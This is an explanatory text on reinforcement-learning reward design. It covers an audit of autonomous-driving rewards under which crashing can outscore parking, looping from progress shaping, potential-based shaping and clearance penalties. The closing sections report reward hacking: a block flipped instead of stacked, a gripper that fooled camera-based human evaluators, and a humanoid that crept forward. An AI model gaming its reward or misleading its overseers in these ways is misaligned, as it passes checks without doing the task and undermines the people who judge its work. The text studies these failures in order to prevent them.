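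Shaping passes the check if the designer used a method known to leave the best policy unchanged, or has a persuasive argument that it does no harm. Otherwise, Knox and colleagues call it unsafe, meaning it could make the learned policy worse.

The reviewers were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping, considered two more arguable, and found none in the other four. The shaped rewards encouraged cars to overtake, steer straight or keep their distance from other vehicles, and one penalised every lane change. That penalty applies even when a car changes lanes to get away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

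Eight of the 10 rewards that the audit examined closely were shaped. None of those eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy. One team, which trained cars for a racing game, did notice that its reward favoured the centre of the track, so the cars stayed there and missed the fastest line.

A term for fuel could also discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, even though fuel use is a real outcome. Knox and colleagues reply that a correctly weighted fuel term would be tiny compared with the harm of a collision, so trading one against the other gives a better result overall. Staying in the centre of the lane is different because nobody wants it for its own sake, so giving up safety for it brings no benefit.

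### A crash compared with a parked car

The next check compares two imagined outcomes. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second outcome, so it should have the higher return.

Knox and colleagues could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, because collisions appeared impossible in the tenth task. They left out discounting and assumed the car drove well apart from the crash. Under seven of the nine reward functions, crashing had a higher return than parking.

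A reward for driving round a roundabout shows how this happens. The car earns its speed in metres per second at every step of 0.1 seconds, up to a best value of 5, and loses 0.1 per step. A collision costs 10, and leaving the lane costs 1. If the whole route takes 25 seconds, the car drives for 125 steps before crashing halfway:

$$125 \times 5 - 125 \times 0.1 - 10 - 1 = 601.5$$

The parked car loses 0.1 per step until the time limit of 50 seconds, so its return is −50. The collision penalty would have to exceed 661.5, about 66 times its actual size, to give the crash a lower return than parking.

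The table gives the returns for five of the nine rewards. The first is the original reward for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CIRL combines imitation with reinforcement learning, and LeTS-Drive steers a car through a crowd. The rewards use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
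| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,341.9 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

A car trained on one of the first three rewards would not crash on purpose, because completing the drive gives about twice as much reward as crashing. This deterrent weakens as the car nears its destination. The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre, so a crash 500 metres from the end loses 500 points, while a crash 10 metres from the end loses only 10. The explicit penalty for total collision damage is 0.00002.

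### The crash rate at which parking pays better

LeTS-Drive and the intersection reward pass this check, but a real car rarely has to choose between staying parked and a certain crash. If it sets out, it will probably arrive but might crash. The third calculation finds the *indifference point*, the success rate at which setting out and staying parked have the same expected return.

Let $p$ be the probability that the car arrives, and let $G$ stand for the return of each imagined drive. At the indifference point,

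$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

If the car arrives less often than this, parking pays better.

Drives differ in length, so Knox and colleagues convert $p$ into kilometres per collision. For every crash there are $p/(1-p)$ completed drives, each of length $L$, and the drive that ends in the crash adds half a length:

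$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right)L$$

#### The intersection reward, step by step

Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross a busy intersection. The car loses 0.01 at every step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and earns 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and that a parked car waits for the full time limit of 20 seconds, or 100 steps. The three returns are then:

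$$G_{\text{success}} = 1 - 20 \times 0.01 = 0.8$$

$$G_{\text{crash}} = -10 - 10 \times 0.01 = -10.1$$

$$G_{\text{parked}} = -100 \times 0.01 = -1$$

The indifference point is

$$p = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} = 0.835$$

Setting out therefore earns more reward on average than waiting, as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six. At that break-even rate, the car completes 5.06 crossings per crash. Each crossing is six lanes, or about 20 metres, so the car travels $(5.06 + 0.5) \times 0.02 = 0.11$ km per crash, counting half a crossing for the one that ends in the crash. A car that crashed every 110 metres would earn the same average reward as one that never moved.

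The result depends on the time limit as well as the penalty. In a version of the task with blocked views, the limit was 60 seconds, which lowers the return for waiting to −3. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the indifference point falls to about 48 metres per collision. With a limit of 202 seconds, waiting would give the same return as crashing. Discounting matters less. A factor of 0.99 per step raises the original indifference point from 110 metres to about 145.

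#### The comparison with human drivers

LeTS-Drive had the strictest indifference point of the nine, at 1.02 km per collision. The paper prints its crash return as −515.71, but this omits the speed-dependent part of the penalty. The full formula gives the −2,341.9 in the table, which reproduces the published 1.02 km.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel per collision reported to the police. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had the worst record of any age group. To estimate the record of a drunk driver of that age, the researchers multiplied the crash risk by 37, a published figure for people over the legal alcohol limit. American society allows 16-year-olds to drive but prohibits drunk driving, so the risk it accepts presumably lies between the two estimates.

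Under all nine rewards, a car could crash more often than the drunk teenager and still earn more reward by driving than by parking. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, it could crash about 2,000 times as often. That ratio implies that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per collision. The designer of the intersection reward would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000 to move the indifference point to that level.

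### The other five checks

Knox and colleagues also check trained policies for loopholes, their name for reward hacking. To test for one, the engineer compares the return for a drive that includes the bad behaviour with the return for the same drive without it. They report no loopholes in the driving papers apart from the racing cars that kept to the centre of the track. This may be because the designers had already tuned away any obvious ones.

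Failing one of the other four checks is only a warning. A reward may omit something that matters, such as the passengers' comfort, and then the car has no reason to brake gently. It may count the same thing twice, such as by penalizing both collisions and repair bills. A paper may leave out part of the problem description, which suggests that the designers did not think it through. Only one of the 10 papers fully described its reward, discount factor, episode endings and step length.

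The last warning sign is trial-and-error design, in which the designer trains a policy, watches what it does, adjusts the reward and trains again. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had worked this way.

Designing a reward by trial and error is practical, but it can fit the reward to one learning algorithm, one simulator and one length of training. If the team then trains for longer, or someone else uses the reward with another algorithm, nobody knows what behaviour it will encourage. Tuning the reward with one algorithm also makes comparisons with others unfair, because the reward suits that algorithm. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases: to adjust shaping that the designer has defined separately from the true reward, and to correct the reward when designers see from a policy's behaviour that they had misunderstood what they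 wanted.

Their own attempts to design a better reward show why designers fall back on tuning. If a car earns reward in proportion to the share of the route it completes, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second.

They suggest combining such terms by expressing them all in money, much as Georgiev and colleagues proposed for robots. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip is worth a total of $20 to everyone involved, one death cancels out the benefit of 580,000 trips. Some outcomes, such as time in court or a frightened passenger, are harder to price.

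### The car that learns not to move

The main objection to designing the reward to require human-level safety is that heavy penalties can cause freezing, and later experiments show that this happens to cars too. *DriveMind* (2025) compares several rewards in simulation, including one that consists only of a penalty of 1 for a collision. Policies trained on it settled at speeds near zero. It didn't reward progress, so parking was the best policy however small the penalty. Another reward in the comparison matches the objection more closely, because it also rewarded driving forward but had large safety penalties. It often produced overly cautious driving.

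Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it in stages. The intersection reward shows why the stages would help. With its other terms unchanged, these are the largest collision penalties at which setting out still pays better than waiting:

| Share of crossings that end in a crash | Largest penalty before waiting pays better |
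|---|---|
| 30% | 5.1 |
| 1% | 179 |
| 0.01% | about 18,000 |

An agent early in training that crashes on three crossings in ten would stop moving under a crash penalty of 10. Once it crashes on only one in a hundred, the designer can raise the penalty to 100 and crossing will still have a higher expected reward than staying put.

The true reward stays fixed throughout, and the reduced penalty counts as temporary shaping. Once the penalty reaches its full value, the shaping ends and the true reward alone determines the best policy. This is more demanding than choosing a low penalty, because the designer has to decide in advance how safe the car must become. Knox and colleagues did not test the method. They list as future work a demonstration that cars can learn from a reward that passes the first three checks.

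### How far the results reach

The audit covers 19 publications, from which Knox and colleagues arbitrarily chose the 10 for close study. These were research projects, mostly in simulators, so the results are weak evidence about the software in commercial cars. One of the nine rewards was for the racing game, where Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply.

Many of the returns rest on assumptions about speed and route length. For most of the CARLA tasks, for instance, the route is assumed to be 1 km because the papers gave no better figure. Different assumptions would move the indifference points, but the ones used here would have to be wrong by a factor of about 2,000 to bring even LeTS-Drive level with the drunk teenager.

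The human figures are rough too. They include only collisions that the police recorded, while a simulator registers every touch, and they average over all kinds of roads, while the intersection task covers only a dangerous crossing. Both differences make the human drivers look better.

### Rewards since the audit

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found many of the same practices. Most of the rewards they reviewed added their terms together, and others used hand-tuned weights. The simplest safety terms gave the same penalty for a gentle bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Abouelazm and colleagues also warn that a car behind an obstacle may earn a higher reward by crashing into it than by waiting, if the penalties for lost time add up to more than the collision penalty.

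At least seven of the publications discussed in their review were also among the audit's 19, so the review is not fully independent evidence of what happened after the audit. They found no comprehensive method for validating rewards apart from the audit's manual checks, which they consider hard to apply to something as complex as driving. The calculations for a crash and a parked car take a few lines, but looking for every behaviour a reward might encourage is much harder.

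*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that used CARLA. The most common reward terms included penalties for collisions, rewards for speed and penalties for leaving the lane centre. Nearly 40 of the papers had a term for deviation from the lane centre or planned path, which the audit would usually class as shaping. The review also lists 11 papers in which the episode ends if the car stays still too long. This rule can discourage freezing, but it also changes the return for a parked car, so anyone repeating the audit's calculation has to include it.

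Neither review calculates indifference points, but the published numbers for some recent rewards are enough for a rough check:

- *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) multiplies forward progress by 1.5 and charges 5 for a collision. If it measures progress in metres, the first 3.3 metres of a drive pay for the crash.
- *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) pays 25 for arriving and charges 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If parking earns nothing, these terms alone make driving worthwhile until 71% of trips end in a collision with a vehicle, or 62.5% in a collision with a pedestrian.
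- *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) pays 1 for reaching the goal and charges 0.75 for each collision. A car that crashes and never arrives does worse than a parked one. But the episode continues after a collision, so a car that hits something once and still arrives earns 0.25, which is better than parking.

A low collision penalty can be deliberate. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) assigns each simulated car a random collision penalty to fill the roads with different kinds of drivers. Each waypoint earns 0.25, and the highest penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second is 2, so even the most heavily penalised car scores higher than a parked one if it passes nine waypoints before such a crash.

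*Beyond Policy Support* (October 2026) deals with the problem more directly. It scores driving in chunks of 3.2 seconds, and a collision sets the return for the whole chunk to −5, regardless of the car's progress. Within a chunk, a crash therefore always scores below standing still, although the car keeps its rewards from earlier chunks. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still uses shaping. It adds up rewards for progress and speed, a penalty for leaving the lane centre and a separate penalty for a crash.

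Some researchers have tried to automate the checks. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the reward and the car as a system of states and transitions, then uses a model checker, a program that searches all possible sequences of states. One query tests whether other rewards can ever offset the penalty for unsafe behaviour. The answer holds only for the simplified model of the car.

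In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, including Knox, turn the comparison of imagined drives into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It measures how well a person's ranking of several runs agrees with their ranking by return under the reward function, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs of runs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs.

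The driving example gives a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so it ranks above parking, though a person would probably put parking first. The other five of the six possible pairs are ordered correctly, so the score is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. Because every pair counts equally, the score would be 0.98 with 100 pairs and only this one wrong, even though the reward would still rank a car that crashes on a tenth of its trips above a parked one.

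When 11 practitioners chose between two rewards for a small grid world, they picked the one that led to better policies 93% of the time with the score and 65% without it. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the score and 20% if not. Each group had only five or six people, so both averages are very uncertain.

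The practitioners who saw the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. The researchers therefore developed a way to learn the reward directly from people's preferences, and used it in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 to produce distinct driving styles. They write that most practitioners still design rewards by trial and error.

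## Rewards for progress and the robot that goes in circles

Knox and colleagues found shaping in most of the driving rewards they audited, but they could conclude only that it might be harmful. In a 1998 bicycle simulation, shaping that rewarded progress towards a goal was clearly harmful.

### A bicycle that rode in a loop

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then to ride to a goal a kilometre away. They used Sarsa(λ), a version of SARSA in which each reward also changes the estimates for earlier moves, with less effect on older ones. One neural network balanced the bicycle and another steered it.

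Balancing alone took a lot of practice. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes a program that learned to keep a bicycle upright. At each time step it received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of the lean, and the angle and speed of the handlebars, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift the rider's weight. The only feedback was a penalty for falling. On average the bicycle fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. In one training run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, cites a reinforcement-learning bicycle that needed 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride in a straight line.

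With learning this slow, a reward for reaching a distant goal would almost never arrive, so Randløv and Alstrøm also rewarded the bicycle whenever it got closer to the goal. They did not penalize it for riding away. *Reward Shaping*, a set of personal notes by FF (2021), explains that this made riding in a circle better than going to the goal. The bicycle learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward again on every lap.

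About twenty years later, other researchers used newer learning algorithms to train a single policy to balance and steer to the goal without shaping. Progress rewards are still common, though, and the same fault can appear in any of them.

### What a lap is worth

Suppose the bicycle starts 10 metres from its goal, and each move changes the distance by one metre. It earns 1 for each move closer and nothing for each move away. On one possible loop, the distance goes from 10 metres to 9, back to 10, out to 11 and back to 10. Two of the four moves bring the bicycle closer, so a lap earns 2.

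With a discount factor of 0.99, riding this loop forever has a return of

$$\frac{1+\gamma^3}{1-\gamma^4} = \frac{1.970}{0.0394} = 50.0$$

Riding straight to the goal earns 1 on each of ten moves, for a return of 9.56. To make this better than circling from the start, the designer would have to add a goal reward of more than 44. At a discount factor of 0.999, the reward would have to be more than about 494, and without discounting or a time limit, no goal reward is large enough.

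A bicycle that circles the goal at a constant distance makes no progress and earns no reward, but almost any other closed path brings it closer for part of each lap, and it earns reward for that part.

A step penalty above 0.5 per move would also make each lap of the loop lose more reward than it gains. But a higher penalty makes short, risky routes more attractive, as it did on the four-by-three grid, so this fix could replace a harmless loop with a dangerous shortcut.

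A better reward also subtracts 1 for each metre the bicycle rides away from the goal, so the gains and losses on a lap cancel almost exactly. Because of discounting, a lap that begins with the approach still earns 0.0002, which adds up to 0.005 over endless laps, while the straight ride still earns 9.56.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that removes the problem completely. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

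$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that adding $F$ leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. A natural potential for rewarding progress is minus the distance to the goal.

The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards over a run of $T$ moves. The first two are

$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\bigr] = \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_0)$$

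The potential of the middle state, $s_1$, appears once with each sign and cancels. The same happens at every later state, so the sum collapses like a telescope and only the two ends are left:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the run never ends, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, as long as the potentials are bounded and the discount factor is below 1. If the run ends in a terminal state with a potential of zero, the term is also zero. In both cases, shaping changes the return by $-\Phi(s_0)$. This amount depends only on where the run started, so the robot cannot influence it, and any policy that was best before is still best.

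The cancellation happens in every run, so it holds for the average over many runs. The theorem therefore applies on a slippery floor, unlike the large-penalty guarantees that assumed deterministic motion. Without discounting, the proof holds only if every run ends.

The table compares the three kinds of progress reward on the bicycle's loop, with a potential of minus the distance and a discount factor of 0.99:

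| Move | Approach only | Approach and retreat | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m to 9 m | 1 | 1 | 1.09 |
| 9 m to 10 m | 0 | −1 | −0.90 |
| 10 m to 11 m | 0 | −1 | −0.89 |
| 11 m to 10 m | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Return from endless laps | 50.0 | 0.005 | 10 |
| Return from riding straight to the goal | 9.56 | 9.56 | 10 |

In the last column, endless laps are worth 10 in total, the same as the straight ride. Standing still is also worth 10, since a parked bicycle earns 0.1 per step forever. The choice between these options depends entirely on the ordinary reward. Each lap still earns a small positive amount, so a designer who adds up one lap without discounting gets 0.40 and might wrongly conclude that the loop is worthwhile.

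The reward for approach and retreat, in the middle column, stops the loop but is not neutral, because it adds 9.56 for reaching the goal and nothing for staying put. Suppose that under the ordinary reward the ride has an expected return of −5, because of the risk of an accident, and staying put has a return of 0. Adding the reward for approach and retreat raises the ride's return to 4.56 and leaves staying put at 0, so the robot sets off. With potential-based shaping, the ride's return is 5 and staying put's is 10, so the robot still stays where it is.

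*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other transformation has such a guarantee without further assumptions about the task. Another shaping reward may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to show that for the task.

### Why terminal potentials must be zero

When a run ends, the sum of the shaping rewards contains the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$. If any terminal state has a nonzero potential, this term depends on how and when the run ended, and the robot can influence both.

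Suppose the designer uses a potential of 20 minus the distance to the goal, to keep the numbers positive. A fall ends the episode, and the software uses the potential at the place where the bicycle fell. If the bicycle falls after nine moves, one metre from the goal, the leftover term is $0.99^9 \times 19 = 17.4$. A bicycle that stays upright but never arrives has no leftover term. Shaping therefore makes falling worth 17.4 more than riding on without arriving, and a penalty of 10 for falling is too small to cancel that difference.

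Setting the potential to zero in every terminal state removes this bonus. The potential was 18 when the bicycle was 2 metres from the goal, so the move that ends in the fall has a shaping reward of $0 - 18 = -18$. This cancels what the bicycle had gained by getting close.

With minus the distance as the potential, the error has the opposite sign. A fall 10 metres from the goal on the first move leaves a term of −9.9, an extra penalty for falling. This changes the task, even if the penalty may seem useful, and the size of the penalty depends on the distance to the goal instead of the harm. The correct shaping reward for that fall is +10. A designer who sees this figure in a log may want to delete it, although the bicycle would have collected the same total by staying upright.

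The mathematical definition doesn't include this special case. *Inverse RL*, a set of online notes, states the formula for every state when future rewards are discounted. On paper, a terminal state can last forever and keep generating shaping rewards of $\gamma\Phi - \Phi$ at each step, which together exactly cancel the leftover term. Software stops at the end of the episode, before adding these rewards, so the potential has to be zero at the terminal state.

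When a time limit truncates an episode, the potential of the last state should instead be kept. With shaping, the estimated value of that state is $V(s_T) - \Phi(s_T)$, so the leftover potential cancels without any correction. Setting the potential to zero would introduce an error.

### Faster learning of the same route

A theorem guarantees that adding potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best. This also limits what shaping can do for safety, because if the best policy under the ordinary reward is dangerous, it is still the best policy after shaping.

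For the cart beside the maintenance pit, with a penalty of 50 for a fall, driving along the pit was worth 15.5 and taking the aisle 13.49. Shaping subtracts the potential of the cart's present cell from both values, so the gap is always 2.01. If the designer gives the cells along the pit a potential of −30, the cart loses reward when it enters them and regains it when it leaves, after allowing for discounting. A larger fall penalty does move the cart into the aisle, because it changes the ordinary reward.

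In this example, the potential that helps learning most is the worst for safety. If $\Phi$ equals the optimal value of each state, the shaped value of driving along the pit is 0 and that of the aisle is −2.01. The cart then needs to look only one move ahead to find the best action, so it learns the route along the pit as quickly as possible.

A later proof shows that a learner that keeps a table of estimates and receives potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose table starts with the potentials as its entries. This kind of shaping is equivalent to a first guess, which experience gradually corrects.

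A pessimistic first guess for the cells along the pit can still make training safer, because the cart may explore those cells later and fall less often. Some of this caution can remain if the network trains for only a limited time. But a designer can't rely on it, because further training makes the cart more likely to learn the optimal route, which crosses the oil.

### Rewards that change the route on purpose

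When a reward penalizes only collisions, the fastest path may pass very close to an obstacle, as it could for RoboBallet's arms. To keep the robot further away, the designer has to change which path earns the most reward. Many rewards do this by also penalizing closeness to obstacles.

In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) studied what happens when an obstacle turns out to be larger than expected. A simulated seven-joint arm had to move its tip past two upright pillars to a goal. In training, the pillars had a radius of 30 mm and drifted by up to 15 mm, and the straight line to every goal hit at least one of them. The policy received the goal and the tip's position and velocity, but no information about the pillars. It could learn their usual positions only because these were the same in every episode.

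The reward charged 0.2 for each step inside a pillar and 0.05 for every step, and paid 5 for arriving. Hao added an *artificial potential field*, a charge that begins 80 mm from a pillar. At a clearance of $d_c$ millimetres it is

$$1.5\left(\frac{80-d_c}{80}\right)^2$$

per step. The charge is 0.375 at 40 mm, 1.15 at 10 mm and 1.5 at the surface. Despite its name, this is not potential-based shaping. The arm pays for being near the pillar and gets no refund for leaving, so every step spent nearby lowers the return. Hao says explicitly that the term changes the optimal policy by design.

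He also tested whether a larger collision penalty could do the same job. An attempt counted as a safe success only if the tip reached the goal without entering a pillar:

| Reward | Clearance in training | Safe success, 30 mm pillars | 40 mm pillars | 55 mm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
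| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Penalty 0.2 plus the field | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The field barely changed safe success at the training radius, and the change was not statistically significant. Its benefit appeared when the pillars grew. Because the policy couldn't detect the change in radius, it followed the same path, and each extra millimetre of radius reduced the clearance by a millimetre. The average clearance was still 22.9 mm at the largest radius. Increasing the penalty fiftyfold helped in a few training runs, but only 2 of 10 kept a safe success rate of at least 50% with the largest pillars, compared with all 30 runs with the field.

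Without the field, even a policy that received the pillars' positions and its distance from their surfaces collided in 83% of attempts at the largest radius. Hao suggests that a collision penalty of 0.2 may have been too small to make a detour worthwhile, though he did not test this.

The wider path was about 19% longer, at 0.57 m instead of 0.48 m, and 5.7% of attempts at the training radius ended with neither a collision nor an arrival. Doubling the weight of the field increased the clearance to 68 mm, but in 3 of 10 training runs the robot never learned to reach the goal, a form of freezing. Halving the weight reduced the clearance to 25 mm and raised the collision rate with the largest pillars to 43%. Setting the field's outer edge at 80 mm does not by itself produce 80 mm of clearance, so a designer has to choose the margin by tuning the trade-off between clearance and reaching the goal.

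A classical planner that used the same kind of field, and was given the true positions and sizes of the pillars, never collided and reached 90% of the goals at every radius. Its paths were more than twice as long, but it adapted to the pillars, which the learned policy could not do.

The simulation also let the arm's tip pass through a pillar and carry on, and it didn't count collisions involving the rest of the arm. Hao chose this set-up because, in early tests where a collision ended the episode, the policy without the field collided every time. A likely reason is that an untrained arm loses reward at every step as it wanders, so a collision stops further losses by ending the episode. Hao didn't compare the field with constrained methods, or with training on pillars of varying size, which would be an obvious alternative in practice.

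#### A penalty that rises steeply near contact

Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, used a steeper charge and tested it on a real arm. Their robot starts from one demonstrated movement and learns to shift points along the path so that it avoids moving obstacles. For each sampled point on the tool that is closer than a minimum distance to an obstacle, the reward falls by

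$$\frac{\beta}{d+\epsilon}$$

where $d$ is the distance, $\beta$ sets the scale, and the small number $\epsilon$ keeps the charge finite at contact. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the charge doubles whenever the distance halves, so it is four times as large at 1 cm as at 4 cm. Hao's field rises by a factor of three between the same distances.

A second term rewards path corrections that point away from the nearest obstacle. It uses the cosine of the angle between the correction and the direction in which clearance grows fastest, so a correction of any length scores 1 if it points directly away from the obstacle and −1 if it points directly towards it.

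The researchers combined these rewards with a guide that draws the path towards positions computed beforehand as safe. They tested two tasks in simulation, with 100 runs each, and repeated one on a real arm in 10 trials. In the first task the arm pushed a moving cube, and in the second it lifted a bar off a moving conveyor. Each cell gives the success rate, the collision rate and the 5th percentile of the minimum clearance, which 95% of runs matched or exceeded:

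| Version | Cube, simulated | Bar, simulated | Bar, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide only | 79%, 12%, 10 mm | 90%, 7%, 29 mm | 60%, 30%, 22 mm |
| Distance rewards only | 77%, 9%, 35 mm | 93%, 3%, 40 mm | 70%, 20%, 27 mm |
| Both | 89%, 5%, 17 mm | 98%, 1%, 37 mm | 90%, 10%, 27 mm |

Adding the distance rewards to the guide cut collisions from 12% to 5% in one simulated task and from 7% to 1% in the other. Collisions also fell in the real trials, but only from three to one. The comparison removes all the distance rewards together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the steep penalty.

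A robot can keep a large clearance and still fail its task. In the cube task, another learning method had the largest clearance, 51 mm, but it kept away from crowded areas and completed the task in only 5% of runs. On the real arm, it never removed the bar.

Neither distance reward preserves the original optimum, because neither is a difference of potentials. The steep penalty applies when the robot is close, as in Hao's field, and the directional reward ignores how far the correction goes. Haque and colleagues state that their rewards provide no formal safety guarantee.

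### Testing a progress reward for loops

Before training a robot, a designer can check whether it could gain reward by going in circles. The basic test is to choose a movement that ends in the state where it began and add up all its rewards, including step penalties. If the total is positive, the robot may collect more reward by repeating the movement than by finishing the task.

Moving back and forth is the easiest loop to check. Like the bicycle's reward, Hao's has a one-sided progress term, which adds 1 for each metre gained and subtracts nothing for retreat. Suppose the arm starts just outside the goal, 3 cm from its centre, and repeatedly backs off by 5 cm and returns. Each cycle adds 0.05 for progress but subtracts 0.10 in step penalties and 0.11 in penalties for distance from the goal, for a net loss of 0.16. The progress term is harmless at this weight, but at a weight above about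 4.2 the cycle would produce a net gain. Hao found that removing the term made little difference to the results.

Some loops gain reward only when the robot moves faster in one direction than in the other. If the software limits the progress reward to between −1 and 1 per step, a robot can approach the goal by 5 metres in five steps, gaining 5, and retreat 5 metres in one step, losing 1. The directional reward of Haque and colleagues has the same weakness, because five small corrections away from an obstacle and one large correction back score $5 - 1 = 4$. Their robot makes only three sets of corrections per episode, so it can't exploit this for long, but a policy that issued ten commands a second could.

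On a small grid with predictable moves, a computer can check every loop. The designer reverses the sign of each reward and runs the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a shortest-path method that detects loops with a negative total. When rewards are discounted, this check can flag harmless loops, such as the one that earned 0.40 per lap under potential-based shaping. The designer should then solve the Bellman equation and follow the optimal policy from each starting square to see whether it reaches the goal.

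When a robot has too many states to list, its training records can help detect circling. If the robot starts 10 metres from its goal and earns 1 for each metre it moves closer, a direct trip can earn at most 10 in progress rewards before discounting. A total of 50 means that it has retreated at least 40 metres in total. Some retreat may be a sensible detour round an obstacle, but if the reward total keeps rising during training while the arrival rate does not, the robot is probably going in circles.

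## Robots that satisfied the reward and missed the task

The bicycle rode in circles because its reward counted progress toward the goal and ignored movement away from it. Other robots have earned high reward without doing the task because the designer measured the wrong quantity, relied on an observer with an incomplete view, left something out of the reward, or assumed a limit that the simulator did not enforce. The fix depends on which mistake the designer made.

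### The wrong quantity

A robot arm learning to stack one block on another can earn the full reward without stacking them if the reward is the height of the upper block's bottom face. If the blocks are 5 cm tall, that face is at 0 cm when the block lies on the table and at 5 cm when it sits on the other block. The arm can also raise the face to 5 cm by turning the block upside down on the table.

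A robot arm rewarded for raising the bottom face of a block can flip the block over instead of stacking it on another. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) mentions this exploit and traces it to work by Popov and colleagues in 2017. Flipping a block takes less skill than stacking it, so training will probably find the flip first. Rewarding the height of the block's lowest point would remove the benefit of flipping, because a flipped block still touches the table. The arm could then earn the reward by holding the block in the air, so the designer should also check that the block stays up after the gripper lets go.

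### An observer with a blind spot

A designer who can't find a good reward formula can ask people to judge the robot instead. Christiano and colleagues tried this in 2017, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning. Evaluators watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The software estimated a reward function from their choices.

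A gripper being trained to grasp an object learned instead to move between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The team fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The gripper was presumably simulated, since Dharna and colleagues place it among cases that arose in software.

The robot could learn this behavior without planning to deceive anyone. Some early movements probably happened to line the gripper up with the object, evaluators preferred those clips, and training made such movements more common. The same thing can happen with any automatic check that relies on one camera.

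### A missing term

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes the most detailed recent case. Its subject is a simulated humanoid whose policy controls ten leg joints and the waist. The shape of the reward caused two faults. The robot crept forward when told to stand still, and on rough ground it kept its waist twisted to the joint's limit.

#### Why the robot crept forward

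Like many walking robots, the humanoid earned a reward for matching a commanded speed $c$ with its actual speed $v$:

$$r = e^{-(c-v)^2/\sigma^2}$$

This is a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve. The number $\sigma$ sets how far the speed can be off before the reward drops sharply, and Bora used 0.5 m/s. When the command is zero, a robot that stands still earns a reward of 1, and one that drifts at 0.2 m/s earns $e^{-0.16} \approx 0.85$.

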